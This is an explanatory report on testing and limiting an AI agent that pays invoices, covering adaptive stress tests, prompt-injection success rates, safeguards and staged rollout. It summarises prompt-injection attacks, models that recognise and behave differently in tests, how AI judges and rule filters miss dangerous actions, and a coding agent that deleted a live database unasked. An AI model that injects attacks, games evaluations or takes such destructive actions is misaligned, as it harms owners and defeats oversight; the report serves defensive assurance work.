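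The search controlled how the pilots flew, so the 18% is not a collision rate. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of nearly six million random encounters from the same traffic model, in which a later version of the system had a near collision in about one of every 5,700 encounters. The search was more useful for showing how failures happen. For example, in some encounters between three aircraft, the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they never gained vertical separation.

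The researchers also searched for cases where only one of two systems fails. In 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which only the new system had a near collision and 22 in which only the system it was to replace had one. Whenever the vendor replaces the model, the invoice agent's deployer could similarly search for bills that the old model handles correctly and the new one does not.

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models that drive simulated cars. The search could hide sensor data, add noise or reword the prompt in a frozen traffic situation, which gave 240 possible settings. In a full search, the models switched between three or more actions in about 45% of settings. Searches limited to about 60 settings found nearly the same share. Picking 60 settings at random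 would also have given about 45%, so this match is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a partial search is efficient. Switching between actions is only a sign of uncertainty, and many of those actions may have been safe.

Stress testing an invoice agent would require a simulator of the mailbox, the ledger and the bank, and a measure of how close a run came to failing. As with splitting, overpayments provide such a measure, but a run may show no sign of trouble before it pays the wrong account.

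### Search by another model

A language model can write the test cases instead. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that alternates between exploring new topics and looking more closely around failures it has already found. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a similar search for failures in agents, where each test also needs a working environment and a program that checks the result. The method groups failures by cause so that developers know what to repair.

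The searching model can also play an attacker that reads the agent's replies and adapts. Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios for this in *Adaptive Adversaries*. The attacker's first message succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time. A deployer that tested only single messages would learn nothing about how often an attacker succeeds with later ones.

Anthropic has tested its models with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. In a web browser, the success rate before safeguards was about 31%.

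### Rerunning the suspicious cases

A model can handle the same input correctly five times and fail on the sixth, so testers may want to rerun some cases many times. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied how to choose which cases to rerun, using chat prompts rather than agent tasks. They ran 5,694 prompts five times each on a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 4,923 of them produced no unsafe answers. When they ran each of those 4,923 prompts 150 more times, 790 produced at least one unsafe answer.

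Before looking at the longer runs, the researchers ranked the 4,923 prompts with a program trained on the results of the short runs. The top tenth contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, 2.54 times as many as a random tenth would. Choosing prompts similar to ones that had already failed did almost as well, finding 2.40 times as many as random choice. The invoice agent's deployer could therefore start by rerunning the bills that most resemble those the agent has already failed on.

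Some of the 790 may be grading errors, because a human reviewer disagreed with the automated judge on about a fifth of the answers it had marked unsafe. The extra runs raised the overall rate of unsafe answers only from 7.50% to 7.54%. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for finding faults than for estimating a failure rate.

### When someone chooses the input

The invoice agent's failure-rate limits don't cover attackers, who choose the bill and can try again after a refusal. A limit for attacks has to specify the attacker's access and number of attempts. For example, the limit could be "An attacker who controls one approved supplier's mailbox and sends up to 100 bills obtains a wrongful payment in at most 1 campaign in 100."

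If an attacker makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to an agent's actions. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

AI developers publish measured figures in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. They cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The last column of the table applies the formula to each single-attempt rate:

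| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The GPT-5.6 figures come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, which draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, so a competitor measured them.

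In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard. If a 1% average comes from one scenario in 100 where the attack always works, 100 attempts against a random scenario have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once. But an attacker who finds the weak scenario succeeds every time. A deployer therefore can't calculate the risk from a single-attempt rate, and has to measure it at the number of attempts in the requirement.

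Newer models resist attacks much better. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

Even a 2.0% success rate could be too high for the invoice agent. If 18 attackers a year each had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, and each success cost over $100,000, the deployer could expect 0.36 severe losses a year, as many as its limit allows for ordinary failures. The true number could be higher, because attackers can copy a bill that has worked.

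The attacker's access to the agent matters as much as the number of attempts. Against Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface the attacker had a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, even with safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in direct messages better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Suppliers' bills are outside content, so the invoice agent's deployer should use figures for attacks that arrive that way.

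To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100 attack campaigns succeeds, the deployer needs 299 simulated campaigns without a success, counting each campaign as one trial however many bills it contains. The result covers only attackers who are no more skilled than the testers. Willison (2026) says that 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advises against deploying an agent where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. The deployer therefore also needs hard limits on the damage a successful attack can do.

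### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The leading models did far better than chance. Given one transcript of each kind, four open models would rate the test as more test-like about 78% to 81% of the time.

Models don't necessarily use this ability unprompted. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation, though a model can recognise a test without saying so. The same paper describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. So part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

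Evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another study, which used open models, such changes had at most small effects on the models' answers.

This mainly weakens claims that a model will choose to behave well because it did so in tests, for instance that it won't hide a mistake or work around a payment rule. Claims about how often the model misreads a blurred decimal point are probably less affected, since misreading isn't a choice. It doesn't affect Xu's results on harnesses, because no model was running during the trials. A failure in a test still disproves a claim that the model never fails in that way, but a model that believes the scenario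 isn't real may take more risks than it would in use, as Anthropic's security tests suggest.

The invoice agent's testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by replaying real bills from the archive. They can also run the same bills with and without a "test" label. If the results differ, the test results are a poor guide to live behaviour. Matching results don't show that the tests are a good guide, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

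### Citing stress tests in a requirement

The invoice agent's deployer could add these entries to its requirement:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named scenarios | Lost bank confirmation, bill in yen, new bank file format, two bills with the same number: no serious or severe failure in 299 different bills for each |
| Search effort | 100,000 runs of adaptive search, by a method that finds at least 18 of 20 planted faults |
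| Attackers | Control of one approved supplier's mailbox and up to 100 bills: a wrongful payment in at most 1 campaign in 100 |
| Known failures | Repair, retest and a new search before the agent returns to work |

Testing a named scenario repeatedly can also support a claim about its failure rate. After 299 clean runs with a lost confirmation, the deployer can claim that at most 1 in 100 lost confirmations leads to a serious failure. If the bank loses 1 confirmation in 5,000, such failures affect at most 1 in 500,000 invoices, which is one-fiftieth of the limit for serious failures.

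The entry on search effort is necessary because a deployer may find no failures simply because it did not look for them. The entry should record the number of runs, the testers' tools and access, and the share of planted faults they found.

One clean run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the agent failed on a bill in 1 run out of 5 before the repair, testers need at least 14 clean reruns, because an agent that still had that failure rate would pass 13 in a row more than 5% of the time. They should also test similar bills, in case the repair works only for the one they found.

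The search for failures also has to start again after each repair. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, note that once a design changes, the failures predicted for the old one are probably out of date. They alternate between repairing the design and searching for new failures, for both robots and power grids. Princeton University recommends regular retesting even when the deployer has changed nothing, because the vendor may have updated the model.

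The deployer should keep some test scenarios secret from the people who repair the agent. Otherwise, they may fix the failures in the scenarios they know about and little else.

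## Can limits on the agent's actions cap severe harm?

If a severe failure is too rare to test for, a deployer can try to make it impossible or limit the harm it causes. Both require hard limits, which restrict the agent from outside the model and hold regardless of what the model outputs. Fail-safe design in aviation similarly requires that no single failure can destroy the aircraft.

An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen without such limits. A coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. When it had a problem with its login details, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud host. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, according to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026). The volume also held the live database and its recent backups, and the newest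 backup stored elsewhere was three months old.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had broken its own rules by guessing and by running a destructive command nobody had requested. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent's access token was intended for a limited function but had broad permissions. A prompt instruction can make deletion less likely, but a token without delete permission makes it impossible.

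### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Harm it bounds | How the deployer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Which accounts, suppliers and records the agent can affect | Prove properties of the access rules; try forbidden actions with the agent's own credentials |
| Spending and rate caps | Total loss in a given period | Submit payments at and just above the cap, including several at once |
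| Staged or reversible actions | Errors that someone notices before the action becomes final | Cancel test payments during the delay; undo test deletions |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Data loss, which shrinks to changes since the last copy | Restore a full copy regularly; try to delete it with the agent's credentials |
| Approval for irreversible steps | Errors that the reviewer recognises | Plant wrong requests among the real ones |

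*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides permissions into five levels. For the invoice agent, these levels would determine which tools it has, whether the current step needs a given tool, which suppliers and amounts it can enter, which data a tool can return to it, and how much authority it can pass to another agent.

Permissions can also combine in unexpected ways. If one agent can add approved suppliers and another can pay them, the two together can pay anyone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before deployment.

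*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that where a deployer enforces a rule determines which actions the rule can block. If the invoice agent paid bills by clicking through the bank's website, a filter on its clicks could hardly distinguish a $900 payment from a $90,000 one, but the bank's server would have the amount. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) similarly finds that such rules are a poor fit for agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. It also describes writing the rules as an unsolved problem, because the only person available to write them may be a user with no security expertise. Rules for the invoice agent are easier to write, because accounts departments usually have payment rules already.

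Testing an access rule covers only the requests that someone tried. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the rules, can cover every possible request. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describes a system in which the owner of the data sets a maximum level of access, and the rules for a particular agent can only narrow it. In simplified form, if O is the set of requests the owner permits and A is the set the agent's rules permit, then

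allowed requests = O ∩ A

No request outside O gets through, however badly someone writes A. Millstone, of the software company Redpanda, proves this property under stated conditions and uses tests to check that the program matches the mathematical model. The proof can't show that the owner chose the right maximum. The evaluation also omits the controls that matter most for the invoice agent, including limits on live write actions, human approval, and caps on totals over time.

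Delays and approvals protect less reliably than caps because they depend on someone noticing the error. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. If a clerk approves 500 payments a day and 1 in 10,000 is seriously wrong, a wrong one would appear about every 20 working days, which is rare enough to make approval a habit. Planting wrong payments measures how many the clerk catches and gives the clerk a reason to keep looking. The clerk should also check each payment against the original bill, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

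### A cap of $50,000 a day

Suppose the invoice agent's bank enforces a cap of $50,000 a day. The agent pays out $9 million a day across 10,000 invoices, which average $900 each. If the cap covered all payments, the agent would be useless because it would reach the cap after about 55 invoices.

The cap therefore has to apply only to payments that the bank can't match to a purchase order for delivered goods. The purchasing system, which the agent can't change, sends the bank a list of these orders. When a payment matches an order's account, currency and amount, the bank makes the payment and closes the order, so the agent can't pay for the same order twice.

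No single unmatched payment can now cause a severe loss. An error has to continue until the losses exceed $100,000, which takes more than two days if the cap applies to every 24-hour period:

maximum loss = $50,000 × (full 24-hour periods before someone stops the error + 1)

An error that staff stop after 40 hours can cost at most $100,000, which is still in the serious class. One that runs from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday can cost $150,000, so the bank should hold unmatched payments over the weekend. The deployer also has to check how the bank defines a day. If the allowance resets at midnight, the agent could spend $50,000 each late on Monday, on Tuesday and just after midnight on Wednesday, or $150,000 in little more than 24 hours.

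The claim about severe losses now depends on the cap and on detection time. To test the cap, the deployer can submit payments of exactly $50,000, one cent more, and the equivalent in other currencies. It should also have two copies of the agent pay at the same moment. If $30,000 of the allowance remains and both copies check it before either pays, both could spend the full $30,000.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this kind of conflict by changing a database between the last check and the agent's action. Safeguards that only checked beforehand let unsafe actions through. A guard that checked every condition in the same database transaction as the action allowed no unsafe actions in 216 runs. By themselves, those runs would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.4%. The better reason to trust this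 guard is that its design leaves no gap between the check and the action.

To test detection, the deployer can plant 299 wrong payments to accounts it owns. If staff stop every one within 48 hours, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100 similar errors lasts longer. To meet the severe-harm limit of 1 in 10 million, such errors may then begin on at most 1 in 100,000 invoices. Checking that rate takes about 300,000 test invoices, instead of the 30 million needed to check the severe-harm limit directly.

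The cap doesn't limit matched payments. If someone in purchasing enters a false order for $200,000 and marks the goods as delivered, the bank will pay it.

### Splitting a rate between agent and safeguard

Suppose instead that the bank can't offer this cap, and the deployer relies on a program that compares each payment with the purchase order. Call it an attempt when the agent prepares a payment that would cause a severe loss if it went through. Then

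P(severe failure) = P(attempt) × P(safeguard passes it, given an attempt)

Limits of 1 in 10,000 on the first factor and 1 in 1,000 on the second multiply to give the limit of 1 in 10 million on severe harm, as in the earlier example of a second model that checks payments.

For 95% confidence in both figures together, the deployer can allow each test a 2.5% chance of misleading it. The number of failure-free trials is then about 3.7 ÷ p instead of 3 ÷ p:

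| What the deployer tests | Limit | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without an attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 |
| Attempts that the safeguard stops | 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 |
| Total | 1 in 10 million | about 40,600 |

Direct testing would need 30 million trials. The formula holds even if the agent and the safeguard tend to fail together, because the second probability is the chance that the safeguard fails on a real attempt. But at one attempt per 10,000 tasks, the deployer would have to run about 37 million tasks to collect 3,688 real attempts, more than the direct test requires. To test less than that, the deployer has to invent most of the attempts, for instance by changing the amounts on correct payments. The result is then valid only if the safeguard is no better at stopping invented attempts than real ones.

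### When one cause defeats both

Suppose 10% of the agent's real attempts come from bills in yen that it reads as dollars, and the safeguard compares amounts but ignores currencies. A bill for 150,000 yen, worth roughly $1,000, then matches its purchase order even though the agent is about to pay $150,000. The safeguard passes all of these attempts and 1 in 1,000 of the others:

1/10,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

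This rate is a hundred times the severe limit, or one severe loss every ten days instead of every 1,000. Making the safeguard perfect on the other 90% of attempts would hardly change the result. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. Here the beta factor would have to be about 1 in 1,000 or less to keep the overall rate within twice the limit.

If all the invented attempts were in dollars, the safeguard could stop all 3,688 and the deployer would never discover the problem. Of the same number of real attempts, about 370 would get through. Even a few real attempts, collected from stress tests or near misses, are valuable. If the safeguard stops 29 out of 29 real attempts, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that it lets through fewer than 10%. With an attempt rate of 1 in 10,000, that supports an overall rate of about 1 in 100,000 for attempts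 that get through.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using another company's model as the safeguard may not remove common causes of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how different a set of models is.

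Majority voting doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

A vote also adds a component that can fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, write the failure rate of a three-model vote as

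v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

where v is the failure rate of the program that counts the votes. No number of extra models can bring the total below v. In their test, three models extracted hazard warnings from web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model made no errors in 90 runs and the vote made one. Nine chemicals are too few to show which is more reliable.

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from approving payments. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, comes closer with 560 dangerous agent actions that a safeguard should block. The safeguards were AI judges and a set of 174 fixed text patterns:

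| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The last column is ln(observed joint rate) ÷ ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the two separate miss rates. It equals 2 if the errors are independent. For two AI judges it is only slightly above 1, probably in part because some actions are hard for any model to judge.

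The result for fixed rules is encouraging, but only seven actions got past both safeguards, too few to show that the two fail independently. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions in areas they didn't target. Nobody was trying to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew their patterns could write an action that matches none of them. Yang also found that adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate by 20% but stopped none of the actions that had got past both the existing rules and three judges. A deployer should therefore measure the safeguards together, since a better score for one may add no protection.

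One judge missed 1.4% of the actions when referrals to a person counted as catches, and 9.8% when they didn't. A deployer can use the lower figure only if someone reviews the referred actions and decides correctly.

When two models check an action, sharing a data source can be worse than sharing a model. Zheng and colleagues had two small models vote on changes to computer systems when some of the data were out of date. Two different models approved 62.9% of unsafe changes when they read the same source, and 22.9% when one of them read an independent source. Switching models had a much smaller effect than switching sources. The advantage of a second source didn't reappear in a check on financial documents, so it may depend on the task or on how capable the models are. Still, a model that checks the invoice agent's payments should probably, like a grader, work from purchasing records instead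 of the scan.

### Trusting the guard instead of the agent

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for what they call the dependability perspective: engineers should trust a learned model as little as possible, because neither testing it nor inspecting its design can establish that its failure rate is very low. Engineers should instead rely on simpler guards that check the model's actions and that they can examine by conventional methods.

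Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with trying to make the model itself trustworthy through training and testing. They see value in both approaches and expect many systems to need a mixture.

The argument works best when a guard can get its information without AI. A conventional navigation system can detect when a drone has left its permitted airspace and turn it back. A guard for a self-driving car needs to locate pedestrians, which usually takes another learned system. If the guard relies on the car's own perception system and that system misses a pedestrian, the guard won't brake. The invoice agent's daily cap is like the drone's boundary, since the bank only has to add up payments. Checking a payment against a scanned bill is more like guarding the car, because something has to read the scan.

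A guard with no faults also removes the common-cause problem, because no input can defeat it. Suppose engineers examine the few hundred lines of code behind the cap and are 99.9% confident that the code works correctly on every input. Multiplying the remaining 0.1% by an attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 again gives 1 in 10 million. But this figure mixes a degree of belief with a failure rate. The actual failure rate is zero if the code is correct and could be as high as 1 in 10,000 if it has a fault. A deployer that uses this argument should report the two numbers separately.

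Simple guards tend to intervene crudely. For example, an emergency brake that can't distinguish a cardboard box from a wall will stop for both. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying the arrangement in nuclear power plants, where a second system keeps the plant within safe limits so that the emergency shutdown rarely has to act. The second system can be assured less thoroughly because safety doesn't depend on it. An AI checker would suit this role for the invoice agent. It could catch most wrong payments before they use up the cap, and its mistakes would matter less because the cap would still apply.

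### The three-layer proposal

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine the guarantees of several guards into one claim. Each layer's contract states that if an assumption holds, the layer will meet a guarantee with a given probability. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

Before work begins, the user layer checks that a plan is authorised and follows policy. The operational layer checks that current conditions are within the operating domain, and the functional layer restricts actions as they happen. For the invoice agent, the three layers could be the payment policy, a check for unfamiliar bank file formats, and the spending cap.

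Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. They assign the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92:

| Assumption about the layers | Calculation | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about how failures overlap | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | at least 0.770 |
| Failures are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 |
| Earlier layers filter out plans that later ones would handle badly | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

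The last row uses the chain rule of probability, where 0.94 and 0.96 are the later layers' success rates given that the earlier layers succeeded. The result is exact if those rates are right, but they are assumptions too. A second exact formula in the paper gives a different result, 0.826, because its made-up inputs don't agree with the first set. The paper also gives 0.830 as a lower bound, which can't be correct if the exact value is 0.826.

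Even the best of these figures means that something goes wrong about one time in seven. The layers protect against different dangers, so the robot is safe only if all three work, and in the worst case their failure rates add up. By contrast, the agent's and safeguard's failure rates multiply because the safeguard can still stop the same payment. To guarantee a failure rate of 1 in 10 million overall without knowing how the failures overlap, three equally reliable layers would each need a rate of about 1 in 30 million. The proposal helps a deployer organise its argument, but each layer still needs evidence, and it is hard to compensate for a weak layer by improving the others. If the operational layer's reliability drops to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum for the whole system falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

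Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers because the necessary information arrives at three different times. Nobody can check current conditions before observing them, or the course of an action before it starts. This is a good reason to check at all three times, but it is less convincing as proof that the layers must be separate, because they count a single program that makes all three checks as a hidden three-layer design. They reply that hidden layers are harder to audit.

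They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities for agents. The steps of a run depend on each other, several layers may rely on the same model, and a new model requires new estimates. They present the formulas as a target for certification and don't consider them ready for use.

### Harms that no cap expresses

The bank can stop a payment at $50,000, but a leak has no comparable running total, and finding it quickly doesn't undo it. The deployer can instead limit how much information the agent can access. If each run handles one bill and keeps no memory of the others, it can leak only one supplier's bank details. The same fault would have to recur in more than 100 runs to count as a severe failure under the deployer's rules.

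Filters on outgoing messages can catch some leaks. Millstone's tests distinguish answers that contain an exact protected value from those that reveal a protected fact in other words. An ordinary program can search for an exact account number, but recognising that an email hints at a supplier's financial trouble takes a person or another model, which brings back the problem of correlated errors.

Harm from bad advice is even harder to cap. Suppose the invoice agent tells a clerk that a supplier's new account is genuine, and the clerk pays $200,000 into it on their own authority. The agent's cap doesn't apply because the clerk made the payment. The deployer could extend the cap to the clerk's payments, or require a phone call before anyone uses a new account. If an agent only gives medical or legal advice, there may be no later step to restrict. The deployer can limit the topics and the users,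 but otherwise it has to rely on measuring how often the advice is wrong.

### Usefulness lost

A deployer also has to measure how much legitimate work its limits block. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems by the requests they wrongly refuse and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

Limits can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes on its own. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that chose which checks to run before each action and when to refer the action to a person. It kept unsafe actions to 1.9% of tasks, but the agent completed only 38.2% of tasks safely without a person. The test contained far more faults than ordinary work would, so an agent in normal use should complete more. Unsafe actions rose to between 16% and 26% of tasks when the controller encountered types of fault it hadn't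 been trained on.

Bills average $900, so the invoice agent's cap allows 55 payments a day on bills that don't match a purchase order. Clerks can take another 500 under the 5% limit on referrals, so about 94.5% of bills have to match. If only 90% match, 445 bills a day go unpaid. If a supplier stopped deliveries over unpaid bills, the company could lose more than $100,000, a severe loss caused by the cap itself. Raising the cap to about $450,000 would clear the backlog, but a single bad day could then cost more than four times the severe threshold. The deployer would do better to get more suppliers to put order numbers on their bills.

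## What can evidence from operation add?

Operation exposes the invoice agent to things that a test environment leaves out, such as a supplier's new bill format or a clerk who ignores alerts. It also puts real money at risk before anyone knows the failure rate. Staged deployment is a compromise in which the deployer starts with few tasks and small payments, counts failures in each severity class, and expands only as the evidence improves.

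### Starting small

The first stage can be shadow mode, in which the agent prepares payments but clerks still make them, and the deployer compares the agent's payments with the clerks'. Shadow mode can cover all 10,000 bills a day at no risk. But the agent's payments never reach the bank, so shadow mode can't show whether the agent would pay a bill twice after a lost confirmation.

Live payments can. Suppose clerks check the first 1,000 and find no serious error. The 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000. The deployer tolerates one serious failure a day, so it can let the agent pay about 333 bills a day. After n payments without a serious failure, the rule is

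bills per day = tolerable failures per day ÷ upper bound on the failure rate ≈ n ÷ 3

If nothing goes wrong, the agent reaches 10,000 bills a day in about two weeks. That is too fast, because many errors are discovered only when a supplier sends its monthly statement. If the deployer counts a payment as correct only after 30 days, the agent takes about 11 weeks to reach full volume.

The deployer can't control severe losses by limiting volume, because by the same rule, 1,000 correct payments would allow the agent only one bill every three days. The deployer has to limit how much the agent can lose instead. If the cap on payments without a matching order starts at $5,000 a day, an error would have to continue for 20 days before losses exceeded $100,000. The deployer can also restrict the agent to bills under $1,000 at first, but correct payments of small bills are weak evidence about large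 ones, so the large ones should stay in shadow mode meanwhile.

### Bounds and alarms for daily checks

The rule of three assumes that the deployer chose the number of tasks in advance, so a deployer who checks the results every day needs a different bound. An extension of the sequential test described earlier provides one. For each possible failure rate p, the deployer calculates

R(p) = ½ × P(results if the rate is 0) ÷ P(results if it is p) + ½ × P(results if the rate is 10⁻⁵) ÷ P(results if it is p)

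The upper bound is the largest p for which R(p) is below 20. R(p) starts at 1, and if p is the true rate, its expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The second term is needed because the first assumes a rate of zero, which makes any failure impossible, and so becomes zero after one failure.

Daily checking requires few extra tasks while the agent makes no serious errors. The bound falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 31,400 tasks, compared with 29,956 for the fixed test. With one serious error, daily checking requires about 66,600 tasks, compared with 47,400 for the fixed test.

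This bound assumes a constant failure rate, so it reacts slowly when an agent gets worse. After a year with no serious failures, 100 in a single day would still leave the bound below 1 in 10,000. The deployer therefore also needs an alarm that gives recent failures more weight. The statistician E. S. Page proposed one in 1954, the cumulative sum chart. To detect a tenfold rise above the serious limit, it works like this:

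1. A score starts at 1.
2. Each serious failure multiplies it by 10, and each other task multiplies it by about 0.9991.
3. Whenever the score falls below 1, it returns to 1.
4. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1 million.

If the agent's failure rate is at its limit, false alarms occur on average at most once every million tasks, or every 100 days. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the alarm sounds after about a day.

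### Error budgets and near misses

Software operators often turn a limit into an error budget, the number of failures they will tolerate in a period. The invoice agent's monthly budget is 3,000 minor failures and 30 serious ones. If the agent uses up the budget before the month ends, the deployer either repairs faults and makes no other changes, or returns to a smaller stage.

A budget is a management rule and a poor statistical test. An agent exactly at the serious limit would exceed its monthly budget of 30 failures in about 45% of months. The deployer would need a month with at most 20 failures to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. For severe failures the monthly budget is 0.03, so a single failure uses up nearly three years' budget.

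Near misses are errors that a safeguard or a person stops in time. They are more common than severe losses, and each one shows how a loss could happen. But counting them does little to lower the severe failure rate that a deployer can claim. Suppose the agent prepares a severely wrong payment on 1 in 100,000 bills, and the safeguard stops all 37 that occur in a year. The deployer can then claim that the safeguard misses fewer than 8% of them, which implies a severe failure rate below about 1 in 1.3 million bills. A year without a severe loss supports almost the same figure, even if near misses aren't counted.

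A falling number of near misses is also ambiguous. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about disengagements, when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Fewer disengagements may mean that the car has improved, or that drivers trust it more and no longer step in when they should. A clerk who has seen months of correct payments may likewise stop checking them carefully.

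### Adding earlier evidence

By the time an agent goes live, the deployer has test results and knows how the agent's safeguards work. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with operating results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those statements.

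Suppose the deployer is 90% confident that the serious failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵, and wants to claim that it is below 10⁻⁴. After n tasks without a serious failure, its confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence (0.9), ε is the rate it refers to (10⁻⁵) and p is the limit (10⁻⁴). The formula puts the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻⁵, the worst rate it allows. It puts the other 10% only just above 10⁻⁴, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one.

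The chance of no failures in 10,000 tasks is 90.5% at the lower failure rate and 36.8% at the higher one. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.814 and 0.037, so the worst-case confidence is 0.814 ÷ 0.851, or 95.7%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Worst-case confidence in the claim after 10,000 tasks | Failure-free tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 8,300 |
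| 50% | 71.1% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 57,100 |

In the first row, the 10,000 tasks raised confidence only from 90% to 95.7%, so most of that confidence came from the prior. The 95.7%, unlike the confidence level of a zero-failure test, is the probability that the agent meets its limit, given the prior and the results.

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to cars. With Kalra and Paddock's method, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With the formula, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

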